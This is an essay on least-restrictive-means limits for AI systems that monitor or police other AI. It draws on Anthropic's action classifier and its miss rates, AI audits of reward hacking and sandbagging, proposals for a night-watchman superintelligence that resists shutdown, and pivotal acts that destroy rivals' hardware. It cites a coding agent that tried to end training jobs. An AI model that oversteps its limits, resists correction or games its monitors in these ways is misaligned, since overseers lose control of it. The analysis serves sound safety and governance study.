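# Least restrictive means as a design constraint for AI that polices other AI

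## What a policing AI is, and what "only as much as necessary" asks of it

A policing AI is an AI system used to monitor, inspect, restrict or stop the development or running of other AI systems. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark described an extreme version called the Gatekeeper, a superintelligence, which the book defines as a general intelligence far beyond human level. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary of the book's twelve possible futures, gives the Gatekeeper's goal as "interfering as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another superintelligence".

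The Gatekeeper mostly leaves people alone. Helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans are everywhere, and some people have merged with machines. But technological progress is, in Conn's words, "forever stymied", which is odd given that the Gatekeeper has orders to interfere as little as possible. A plausible explanation is that further progress would eventually let someone build a second superintelligence. If so, even a Gatekeeper that follows its instruction perfectly has to hold progress below that point. The loss would then follow from the Gatekeeper's purpose, and choosing less restrictive methods would not prevent it.

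A policing AI's mandate is its written purpose and powers. Its target is the project, developer or AI system it acts on. A measure is any single act towards a target, from asking a question to destroying hardware.

### Three jobs

Policing can mean monitoring agents inside one company, enforcing rules on other developers, or preventing rival superintelligences worldwide. These three categories are convenient but not standard. As of late 2026, AI companies routinely monitor agents internally, enforcement across companies is only partial, and worldwide prevention is still a proposal.

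The monitoring is easiest to see in software development, where AI agents (programs that use tools to carry out long tasks on their own) now run commands on real machines. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check on the company's own coding agent. A second AI model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions before they run, except for reading files and editing inside the project, which go unchecked. All other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed.

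Anthropic uses this check on its own staff's sessions and began making it the default for many customers in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three actions that the check stopped inside the company. In one case, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of running software and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs using hundreds of processors. OpenAI's coding agent has a comparable mode.

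Any check like this will sometimes block a harmless action (a false positive) and sometimes let a dangerous one through (a false negative). In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the finished classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped what its user wanted. The second set is small because each case requires that an agent attempt something dangerous in a real session and that someone notice.

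Enforcing rules on other developers requires access to what those developers own. A training run produces a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Training and running a model both take compute, or processing power, which is often counted in arithmetic operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the compute in a training run and verify the cap by tracking AI chips and checking their use. An AI that carried out those checks would be policing other developers, as would one that carried out inspections for a licensing authority or for an AI counterpart of the international nuclear inspectorate. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) lists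 both of these institutions among the more pragmatic proposals.

The nearest thing to a policing AI so far is probably an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken part in a hack, known as the Hugging Face incident, and left behind about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. This was too much for a small team to read, so METR had AI read it, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise its usage limits, so the investigation depended on the company being investigated. METR also warned that one of OpenAI's models, working as an analyst, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The AI in this case only inspected what had already happened, and one with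 the power to halt another developer's training run would go much further.

Later proposals also give an AI the Gatekeeper's worldwide job. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) named after the night-watchman state, political theorists' term for a government that keeps the peace and does little else. A leading power or coalition would build the system, perhaps as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China. Rival superintelligences would be the biggest threat to its ability to keep the peace, so it would either prevent the training runs that might create them or audit the results. Unlike the Gatekeeper, it would also keep improving itself to raise the level of capability it can safely allow others. Others could therefore keep making progress, but how far they could go would depend on how much the system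 itself had improved.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) extends the idea to space. Every probe that leaves the solar system would have to carry such a system, and the system would stay more powerful than anything in the colony the probe founds. Both proposals assume a superintelligence that people can trust to stay within its mandate, and nobody has built one.

### What the phrase leaves open

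Every one of these schemes is presented as restrained, and courts have long applied two principles that require restraint. Under the least restrictive means rule, an authority may take a measure only if no less burdensome one would achieve the purpose. Proportionality is a wider legal test, under which a measure must be suitable, necessary and not excessive for what it achieves. Machine-learning researchers have developed a similar idea called the impact penalty, a term subtracted from an AI's reward (the score it is trained to maximise) in proportion to how much it changes the world or its own power.

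"Only as much as necessary" is incomplete as an instruction. It leaves open what the action must be necessary for, which alternatives it should be compared with, whose burden counts, how sure the policing AI must be before it acts, and who decides. No published specification settles all five questions.

What counts as necessary depends on the policing AI's purpose. Suppose that a laboratory is about to train a superintelligence and can show that it will be safe. The Gatekeeper is meant to prevent any second superintelligence from existing, so it would have to stop the run. Stopping the run would be excessive for the night watchman, which could audit the system and let it through. It also matters how long the restriction is meant to last. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040. The Statement on Superintelligence,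 which had some 68,000 signatures in late 2025 according to *From Slaves to Synths?*, calls for a prohibition with no end date, to last until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Destroying a laboratory's chips might count as necessary under an open-ended prohibition, but it would be excessive for a delay, because locking them up until 2040 would be enough.

With the purpose fixed, there is still the matter of what to compare a measure with. Anthropic's classifier is a good case because it works in two stages, and Anthropic published the error rates for each. A fast filter, with orders to err on the side of blocking, looks at every action that reaches the classifier. A slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged and releases most of it. On its own, the filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions; with the slower stage added, that fell to 0.4%.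 The two stages together are obviously gentler. They are also worse at the job:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed (52 cases) | Staged data leaks missed (1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Under the legal condition of equal effectiveness, a milder measure counts as an alternative only if it achieves the purpose equally well. Read strictly, this condition would rule out the gentler design and require Anthropic to keep the harsh filter, which blocks about twenty times as many harmless actions. Anthropic chose the gentler design anyway. That is probably right for a coding tool, but it gives up some safety for much less interference, and the standard of "only as much as necessary" doesn't settle whether such a trade is allowed, or how much safety can be given up for a given reduction in interference.

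Anthropic writes that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". The classifier is a large improvement over an agent with no checks, but arguably a step back from a person who carefully approves every action. Many people may not be that careful. In a later experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one routine permission request had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have cared less because they weren't working on their own code. Even so, the gap is wide enough that the classifier compares well with actual reviewers, though arguably not with an ideal one.

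The burden of policing does not always fall on the AI being policed. Asking a human to approve each command restricts the agent only mildly but tires the human, who ends up clicking "approve" 97% of the time. A classifier shifts the burden to the agent, which usually has to retry once after a wrong block, and leaves the human uninterrupted. At a larger scale, the burden may fall on people who have nothing to do with the threat. Forethought's nightwatchman would forbid very little, chiefly seizing other people's resources in space, destroying the universe and creating suffering on an astronomical scale. To detect attempts at these things, though, it might have to monitor every large industrial facility in each star system, and nearly all of those facilities would presumably belong to people with no such plans. Forethought concedes that this is incompatible with some conceptions of freedom,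 self-determination and privacy. A policing AI can forbid little and still impose a heavy burden, so a rule that considers only its prohibitions will miss most of that burden.

How sure the policing AI must be is partly a question of arithmetic. Hall and Thompson gave AI auditors agent transcripts that human reviewers had already labelled for misbehaviour. When the auditors were set to falsely flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a better score) and about 80% of the sandbagging (hiding an ability by doing badly on purpose). Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor checks 1,000 projects, of which 10 are forbidden, and that it catches 80% of the forbidden projects and falsely flags 5% of the innocent ones. It would flag 8 forbidden projects and about 50 innocent ones, so roughly six in seven of its flags would be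 wrong. Such a flag may justify asking a question, but it would be a poor reason to erase anyone's model weights.

Making the auditor more cautious does not solve the problem, because it then misses more misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson concluded that the models they tested were very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case. Preventing a rival superintelligence seems to require catching nearly every case, since a single miss could mean failure. Forethought would let the standard vary with the stakes, because a few colonists dodging their taxes would do no great harm, whereas surveillance against an experiment that could destroy the universe has to be extremely robust. That seems sensible, but it also means that the gravest suspicions will justify the most intrusive surveillance, however weak the evidence.

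Someone has to decide what is necessary in each case. With Anthropic's classifier, that is the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking a human for approval, and the user can leave the mode at any time. The night watchman has no user in that sense, and would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims except through procedures agreed in advance. For unclear cases, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests something like a court, made up of humans, AIs or humans with AI help, but leaves open who would appoint it. It also suggests that the superintelligence could simulate a panel of people and do what the panel would agree on. A court could tell the night watchman that it has gone too far. If the night watchman simulates the panel instead, it decides for itself what is necessary, and the limit on its power depends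 on how good the simulation is.

The same essay suggests dividing the work among three systems: one decides what to do, another verifies that the action is within the mandate, and a third carries it out. This would at least separate judging from acting, provided the verifier does not share the decider's mistakes. Forethought would probably oppose the nightwatchman without strong guarantees that it would enforce only its narrow code.

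## Writing the purpose, and asking whether a policing AI is needed at all

Whether a measure is necessary depends on the purpose, so each duty added to a policing AI's mandate can make new measures necessary. A system whose only job is to prevent the training of a superintelligence might need to inspect a chip factory, but it would have little reason to read a chemist's email. If it also had to prevent engineered pandemics, it may well need to read the email too.

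Four published proposals are detailed enough to compare clause by clause. Each opens by describing a limited job for the policing AI, then lists duties that go beyond it.

### Where four mandates grow

The earliest of the four proposals is Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). His AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance, and control a huge number of robots. Its job would be "keeping things on the planet under control" until humanity worked out what kind of superintelligence it wanted and how to build it. It would have orders to hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

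Its goals go beyond what that job requires. The Nanny would also help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of food, water, housing and computers. Goertzel gives no separate argument for this duty, but he seems to rely on it when he answers the objection that if people learned to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180 for it. He replies that they would not be dying in the meantime and would be having "a pretty good time".

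This duty becomes a problem when combined with another goal, preventing technologies that "would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals". If the Nanny only had to guard against catastrophe, that clause would cover rival superintelligences and perhaps ways of hiding from surveillance. Because the Nanny must also end scarcity, the clause could also cover a new industrial process that uses up a metal the Nanny needs for housing. The broader the Nanny's duties, the more technologies the clause lets it prevent. Goertzel does give the Nanny a strong inhibition against anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. That might protect most people from the Nanny, but it would do little for a few thousand AI researchers whose work the majority was happy to see stopped.

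In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin objects to Goertzel's plan because a superintelligent nanny would be hard to control. He proposes using narrow AI instead, meaning systems that are very good at particular tasks, such as finding patterns in surveillance data, but have no general intelligence. The purpose is to stop anyone from creating a superintelligence, but by the third of his plan's four steps, the "AI Police" also control biological risks and nuclear weapons. Turchin adds that whoever runs them would have to take care of all global problems, including climate change. He argues that postponing advanced AI leaves humanity exposed to other catastrophes, which perhaps only AI-powered control of the whole world could prevent. Even if that is true, the same argument would extend the system's purpose to any large danger.

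Turchin's plan has no clause to protect the system's power, because the takeover happens before the policing begins. The intelligence service of a nuclear state would use narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take over the world, and would then do so. To know that it had such a lead, it would already have to be spying on everyone else. Turchin calls the plan potentially "both dangerous and immoral" and does not recommend it. He presents it as the logical course for a hypothetical rational agent. He would much prefer a United Nations committee that countries joined peacefully, though he thinks even that committee would need AI Police.

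*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* starts with a much smaller mandate. The system would keep the peace between countries and prevent catastrophes such as genocide or a bioterrorist attack, leaving ordinary crime to governments. The author expects mild measures to be enough. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would tell it that the invasion could not succeed. It would destroy the weapons only if Russia went ahead, and would do so without injuring anyone.

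The next three duties have a much looser connection to peace. The night watchman would stop countries from claiming parts of space too early, because people today can't speak for future people and don't know what they would be giving up. The author compares such a claim to an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England trades its parts of Canada for the rest of the galaxy. The system would also prevent other kinds of permanent lock-in, such as authoritarian rule enforced by AI. Finally, it would prevent "underhanded negotiation tactics", such as the United States threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad to get Muslim countries to sign a deal. The author includes this duty because countries will have a great deal to negotiate while the world is still unstable.

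This last duty expands the mandate furthest beyond its minimum. The system would have to follow diplomatic talks and decide which threats were unfair, and diplomats make threats all the time. Such a list also has no obvious end. One commenter suggested that the night watchman could also block AI-assisted propaganda, but admitted that legitimate and illegitimate influence are hard to tell apart.

Forethought wants its nightwatchmen to prevent harms instead of punishing them afterwards, because news of a conquered galaxy could take millions of years to reach anyone able to respond. Besides enforcing the three core prohibitions, the nightwatchmen could have the option of enforcing contracts and "maybe" collecting taxes. Enforcing contracts would let people trade over distances at which neither side can check on the other. Someone on Earth might wait two million years to learn that a trading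 partner in the Andromeda galaxy had cheated. Taxes could pay for scientific research or defence against aliens. These are good reasons for having a government, but collecting taxes would require a nightwatchman to know what people own, which it doesn't need to know to stop someone from destroying the universe.

| | Harm to prevent | Added duties | Protecting its own ability to act | Time limit | Amendment |
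|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel | Disaster from runaway technology | Help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity | Block technologies that threaten its goals; avoid changing those goals | 200 years | None, but it must consider that it may be misreading its goals |
| Turchin | Creation of a superintelligence | Control biological, nuclear and climate risks | Take over the world first; leave no blind spots | None stated | None stated |
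| *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* | Invasion, genocide, large-scale bioterror | Stop early space claims, lock-in and underhanded negotiation | Prevent or audit rival superintelligences; resist shutdown outside agreed procedures | None, but the powers can retire it | Consensus of the major powers |
| Forethought | Theft of resources in space, destruction of the universe, astronomical suffering | Enforce contracts; perhaps collect taxes | Keep a decisive advantage in each colony; put a copy on every probe | Possible switch-off once galaxies can no longer affect each other | Updates from "legitimate authorities", for example after a vote |

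Each of these systems has to stay more powerful than whatever it polices, and it can do so in only a few ways. Goertzel's Nanny is strongly inhibited from rapidly changing its own intelligence, so it must keep its lead mainly by holding everyone else back, as the Gatekeeper does. The night watchman stays ahead by improving itself. Forethought's nightwatchmen might monitor industrial build-up and check that any new superintelligence in the colony is either aligned to them or unable to interfere with them. Self-improvement looks like the least restrictive of these methods, since it doesn't have to take anything away from others. But it requires resources, which the night watchman might earn by taking part in the world economy, and a system can justify almost any acquisition as a way of staying ahead.

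A list of prohibitions can be too short. Forethought warns that a code that is too expansive and too hard to update may close off moral and social progress, while one that is too minimal or too easy to update will let rogue actors get around its wording or change it to suit themselves. Forethought's examples of updates suggest a partial solution. In one, everyone votes to add a new prohibition, and in another, someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe and all the nightwatchmen learn to watch for it. Only the vote changes the code's purpose, because the discovery is a new route to a harm that was on the list from the start. A code that defines harms by their outcome can therefore cover the discovery without an amendment.

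### One mandate as a closed list

The night watchman's mandate is a good one to rewrite because it is already close to minimal. The version below is an illustration, not a published proposal, and its number is arbitrary.

1. The system may act only to prevent (a) the armed invasion of one state by another, (b) an attack that would kill more than 100,000 people, or (c) the training or running of an AI system that could bring about (a) or (b) by itself and has not passed an audit for those two dangers.
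2. It may not act against any other harm, however serious.
3. It may defend itself only against an act that would leave it unable to prevent (a) or (b), and only with measures that it could use against those harms themselves.
4. Clause 3 does not allow it to gather resources, to weaken anyone in advance, or to resist inspection, amendment or shutdown by the body that appointed it.

In the original version, an audit has to show that a rival superintelligence won't do anything the night watchman would try to prevent, including space claims and sharp bargaining. Here, the audit only has to show that the rival is safe in two respects.

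Under the shorter mandate, the system would have no power to intervene if a government used AI to make its own rule permanent or sent out probes to claim a large part of the galaxy. Either might be irreversible, which is the best argument for including the duties that the list omits. Extortion in negotiations is easier to leave out, because countries have always had to deal with it. An attacker could also evade the mandate by planning three separate attacks that kill 50,000 people each, the kind of evasion Forethought has in mind.

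The limits on self-protection have drawbacks too. A state could build up hardware for ten years without taking any single step that would disable the system, and by the last step it might be too late to stop the state. Forethought's monitoring of industrial build-up would catch this, but clause 4 arguably rules out acting on what it finds. A system that cannot gather resources also cannot easily improve itself. As other developers' AIs get better, it will find more of them too hard to audit and will have to refuse them under clause 1(c), so limiting the police ends up restricting the targets more. The appointing body could pay for upgrades that it thought justified, but then much depends on that body, and clause 4 leaves the system with no defence if someone captures it.

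### Whether treaties and chip limits would do

The test of necessity also applies to the policing AI as a whole. If a less burdensome arrangement would prevent a dangerous superintelligence equally well, the policing AI is unnecessary.

The proposals are hard to compare because they make different assumptions about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue reliably what its builders intend. The night watchman's author supposes that researchers have basically solved it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes that nobody knows how to solve it and that AI developers are not on track to find out in time. If that is right, a superintelligent police force would itself be the kind of danger it is supposed to prevent. The night watchman's author also suggests a more conventional treaty for a world in which AI advances gradually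 and people do not fully trust it. For now, a treaty only has to outperform weaker policing AIs and doing nothing, because nobody can build a trustworthy superintelligence.

The most complete text of such a treaty is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its numbers are best guesses by drafters who say they are not policymakers. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to an international agency before they start, and may go ahead if the agency has not responded within 30 days. Smaller runs are free of oversight. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (an AI chip made by Nvidia; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025) must be kept in a facility that the agency can monitor with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras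 and measurements of power use. The agency can also rerun a declared job to check whether the declaration was true. If the agency has credible information about a hidden site, a majority of its 15-member council can order an inspection, and the host country must give access within 24 hours.

None of this requires a policing AI, but it is not especially mild. The draft forbids any activity that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence, because nobody knows which advance would be the last one needed. This wide purpose covers better training methods, more efficient chips and research into alternatives to machine learning. To enforce the limits on research, the agency could interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and track where people who used to work on restricted topics live and work. The treaty has no end date, and its main text can be amended only if every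 party agrees. But the agency's council can redefine restricted research by a simple majority, so the prohibition could grow without an amendment. As a last resort, states may sabotage AI projects or destroy hardware by military force, if this is "necessary and proportionate".

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would start with a limit of 10²⁷ operations for everything that goes into a model's output, a thousand times the draft treaty's 10²⁴. As of March 2025, nobody had used that many to train a system. He would also limit how fast a model may run to 10²⁰ operations per second. The gap between his limit and the treaty's is partly due to their purposes. Aguirre's caps are meant to prevent a runaway superintelligence, and he leaves less extreme systems to liability law and licensing, whereas the draft treaty has to stop every material advance. The rest of the gap is due to caution.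 *An International Agreement* sets the same limit as the draft treaty on the ground that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. That limit is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations that went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025.

Much of the enforcement Aguirre proposes would happen inside the chips. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key and a licence for a fixed amount of computation. When that ran out, the chip would stop until a new signed licence arrived, so a regulator could switch off a model by declining to sign. The system could require signatures from several parties, so that no one party could control it alone. The system could also check roughly where a chip was. A ground station would send the chip a message and time the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip must be near.

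Aguirre calls this "minimally invasive", since only a few large companies would have new obligations and the regulator could see usage data without seeing the models. His liability rules are milder still. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would have to pay for harm even if nobody could show they were at fault, but they could avoid this liability by building something weaker, narrower or demonstrably controllable. Developers would still decide what to build, although a court could order a halt in clearly dangerous cases. Liability works less well for a disaster that leaves nobody to sue, and Aguirre accepts that large-scale risks ultimately need regulation.

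### Research that needs few chips

Limits on chips weaken as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement* cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a monitoring threshold of 16 H100s would have to drop to a single H100 after about two and a half years to give the same protection, and regulators would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. The paper's main argument against a less burdensome plan is that AI will keep advancing through research if a treaty limits only computing power.

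Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses a similar estimate to work out how long a pause might hold. If the leading developer stops and a rogue project continues with a tenth as much computing power, the rogue project catches up in a little over two years. With a hundredth as much, it takes about four and a half years. These figures are rough. Research would probably slow down during a pause because fewer people would be running experiments, but AI that automates research could speed it up again. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building a world-ending system. But he thinks the difficulty of checking on research is a serious and potentially fatal barrier to a pause that lasts decades.

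Whether a policing AI is necessary therefore depends a lot on how much time the purpose requires. Carlsmith estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. He thinks this is quite achievable for several years, but perhaps not for decades. If a few years are enough, human inspectors and chip limits could plausibly suffice, and a worldwide policing AI would fail the test. *An International Agreement* argues for being ready to stop for much longer, because five years might not be enough to solve alignment.

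A longer halt would require finding secret research projects that use little hardware, and Carlsmith writes that the surveillance needed to be highly confident of this "quickly becomes extremely scary in itself". An AI could do much of that surveillance. It might be less intrusive than human agents if it discarded irrelevant information, but it would also make it cheap to watch everyone. *An International Agreement* estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, so a human agency could probably watch only them. That seems less burdensome than AI surveillance as long as the estimate holds, though it would still be unpleasant for the researchers.

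An AI might be clearly less intrusive than human inspectors at judging whether a new system is safe. A treaty that ever allows progress to resume needs someone to make that judgment, and they may have to see the developer's most valuable secrets. Inside one country, a regulator can do this and keep the secrets from competitors. Between the United States and China, Carlsmith doubts that both sides would trust any international staff enough, and a leak would help the secret projects that the treaty was meant to hold back. He suggests that AI-assisted evaluation could help. An AI that examined the confidential material, reported only its verdict and kept no copy would expose less than a team of inspectors, provided that both governments trusted it, and it would need no power to stop anything.

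Keeping that power elsewhere also addresses Carlsmith's larger worry that international restraint tends to concentrate power. He points out that the US Federal Aviation Administration can certify aircraft without building any. A night watchman, however, has to remain the most capable AI in the world to do its job, so the regulator and the leading developer would be the same system.

### Pivotal acts and slow institutions

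Some people would not wait for a treaty. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, describes an argument he had heard from dozens of people. They argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across all kinds of mental work, could cause human extinction. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, they said, one of those projects will eventually build an unsafe one, so the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. They call such a step a pivotal act, a single act large enough to move humanity onto a safer path.

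Critch largely accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion. A company on its way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first, and it can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. The forcible act is necessary only if this persuasion would fail.

Critch also thinks the plan does harm before anyone carries it out. Other labs that learn of it will fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and will race harder to build a powerful system first. The lab with the plan must hire people who are willing to attack other companies, and those people may come to distrust each other too. Once the lab has a powerful system, it will feel pressure to act before a competitor can stop it. A policing AI with the power to destroy hardware could have the same effect on its targets while it was still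 being built, and an assessment that counts only the measures the AI takes would miss this burden. Critch objects to AI developers being the ones who plan to destroy hardware, not to humanity having ways to do so in an emergency.

One commenter replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." On this view, supporters of pivotal acts would gladly leave the job to the United Nations but see no way to get it to care. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch answers that several states and companies could each build part of an "AI immune system", with much better computer security and a network of devices that disable hardware running rogue AI by electromagnetic pulse. He agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI, that any AI powerful enough to prevent all other AGIs cannot be safe merely by being weak, and he takes this as a reason for no single actor to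 try to prevent them.

In a reply that another commenter attributes to him, Yudkowsky asks who would run these devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence countries would face if they refused. He had talked of burning all GPUs (the chips used to train AI) to be frank about how frightening such plans are. He writes, "It's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague." This seems right for the targets, since someone whose computers stop working loses as much whether one institution or ten made the decision. Dividing the work does lower the risk that one institution will make a terrible mistake or abuse its power, and a process that happens piece by piece is easier to stop halfway.

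Even the divided version would probably contain a policing AI. As another commenter pointed out, people could not do that much monitoring themselves, so computers would have to detect the rogue AI, and the rogue AI could probably hack software complex enough to do that. A false alarm would destroy innocent people's equipment, possibly in another country.

The claim that human institutions are too slow appears in all of these arguments. Goertzel doubts that regulators can keep up with technology unless something like his Nanny enforces their decisions. Aguirre notes that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect, which is partly why he would start with liability. Under the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the head of the agency can tighten the limits on training, chips and research immediately in an emergency, but the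 change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Together with inspections at a day's notice, that should be fast enough for a training run that lasts months, but it would be too slow for an AI that had already escaped and was copying itself. Aguirre's licensed chips would help in that case, at least on hardware that has the controls, because they stop by default without anyone having to decide in time. However, a slow regulator would then also hold up harmless work.

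Getting governments to agree takes longest, and a policing AI does little to speed that up. Under the night watchman proposal, the major powers would settle the AI's duties in advance and verify that its builders trained it to follow them. One reader asked what countries could commit to with such a system that they could not commit to now, and observed that powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial judges even when they could find them. Goertzel concedes that his Nanny would need either more cooperation between the most powerful governments than exists today or one party that installs it without asking everyone else. If governments can cooperate that closely, they can probably also agree to limit chips and admit inspectors. If they cannot, someone would have to impose a worldwide policing AI, which would be a pivotal act.

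## Taking the test from law: how courts decide that a milder measure would have done

Judges in many countries have to decide whether a government could have reached its goal by milder means. Their case law is probably the most developed account of what "only as much as necessary" means, and anyone drafting a mandate for a policing AI could borrow much of it, including the arguments that remain unresolved.

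American law has the strictest version of the test. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The government must then prove that the law is the least speech-restrictive means of serving a compelling interest (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Congress has written much the same test into statutes that protect religious practice. A compelling interest is something crucial, such as national security, rather than something the government merely prefers. Preventing human extinction would presumably qualify, so for a policing AI nearly all of the argument would be about the means.

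### Who has to prove what

The U.S. Supreme Court gave an early statement of the idea in *Shelton v. Tucker* (1960). Arkansas required every teacher in its public schools and colleges to list each year every organisation they had belonged to or regularly supported in the past five years. B. T. Shelton, who had taught in Little Rock for 25 years and belonged to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, refused and lost his job. The law did not require schools to keep the lists secret, and a member of a local citizens' group testified that it hoped to use them to get rid of teachers who supported organisations it disliked.

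The Court accepted that a state may investigate whether its teachers are fit to teach. It struck the law down because many of a teacher's ties to churches, parties and clubs could have no bearing on fitness, and because judges have to consider "less drastic means for achieving the same basic purpose". That phrase is loose, and the majority never worked out whether a shorter questionnaire would have caught as many unfit teachers. It might well have missed a few. A policing AI that demanded every AI researcher's complete correspondence would easily fail this test, even if it occasionally found something useful there.

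Later cases made the comparison stricter. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004) concerned a federal law that made it a crime for commercial websites to post material harmful to minors, punishable by up to $50,000 in fines and six months in prison. A site could defend itself by showing that it checked visitors' ages, for example by credit card. The challengers said that filtering software on home computers would restrict adults less. The Court held that the government had to prove that filters would be less effective than the law, and had not done so.

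The Court agreed with the government that filters were imperfect, but nobody had given the trial judge figures on how often they blocked too much or too little. The best evidence available favoured filters. A commission that Congress had set up scored them between 6.5 and 7.4 for effectiveness, against 5.5 to 5.9 for two kinds of age check. The Court therefore left a temporary order against the law in place and sent the case back for trial.

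Under this rule, the milder measure must be used when the evidence is missing. A policing AI that could not tell whether an inspection would work as well as a shutdown would have to inspect. That default is sensible for websites, but much harder to accept if a single failure could be a catastrophe.

In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores, Inc.* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court pointed to a milder measure that the government already used. Federal rules required employers' health plans to cover contraception, and the owners of some companies objected on religious grounds to four of the methods. Refusing could have cost Hobby Lobby, a chain of shops, as much as $475 million a year. Under an existing arrangement for religious nonprofits, the insurer paid for contraception separately, instead of the employer. The Court held that extending this arrangement to the companies would serve the government's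 stated interests "equally well", so the government could not insist on the harsher rule.

The opinion also limits how broadly the government may describe its purpose. Citing "public health" was not enough; the government had to show what it would lose by exempting these particular employers. By the same reasoning, a policing AI would have to show what halting a particular training run would add, rather than cite the danger of superintelligence in general.

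The majority also thought that the law may sometimes require a government to spend money to avoid burdening people. By that standard, the cost of extra computation would be a poor reason to leave out the slower second stage of Anthropic's classifier.

In *Holt v. Hobbs* (2015), Gregory Holt, a Muslim prisoner in Arkansas, wanted to grow a half-inch beard. The prison authorities refused, saying he could hide contraband in it or shave it off to disguise himself. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the authorities had to prove that no milder rule would work, not merely explain their refusal. Guards could search the beard or have Holt run a comb through it, and they could photograph him with and without it. The prison already allowed quarter-inch beards for men with skin conditions, and it let all prisoners grow longer hair on their heads, where contraband is easier to hide.

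Most other states and the federal government allowed prisoners to grow half-inch beards. The Court expected Arkansas to give persuasive reasons for being different, though it did not treat the others' practice as binding, and Arkansas had none. Policing AIs could easily be compared in the same way. If one inspectorate can verify a data centre with cameras and power meters, another that wants the developer's source code should have to explain how its targets differ.

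### When a milder measure makes no difference

American courts do not always require the least restrictive means. In *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), students challenged a state university's rule against commercial activity in its dormitories, which had stopped parties for selling housewares. The Supreme Court held that a restriction on commercial speech must be narrowly tailored, but that this requires only a reasonable fit between the goal and the means, so a rule can pass even if a milder one is possible.

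The difference decided *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas requires websites to verify that their visitors are adults if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The challengers again proposed filters. This time the U.S. Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary but need not be the least restrictive option. The Court upheld the law six to three, and the majority said it would have done so even if filters worked as well or better. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan objected that Texas could now reject a method that protected children just as well and burdened adults less.

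The majority chose the lighter test partly because it feared that strict scrutiny would endanger ordinary age checks in shops. It said strict scrutiny is useful only if laws almost always fail it. In practice, laws may survive more often than that. Adam Winkler's 2006 study of federal court decisions found that laws survived strict scrutiny about 30% of the time, and nearly 60% in religious liberty cases.

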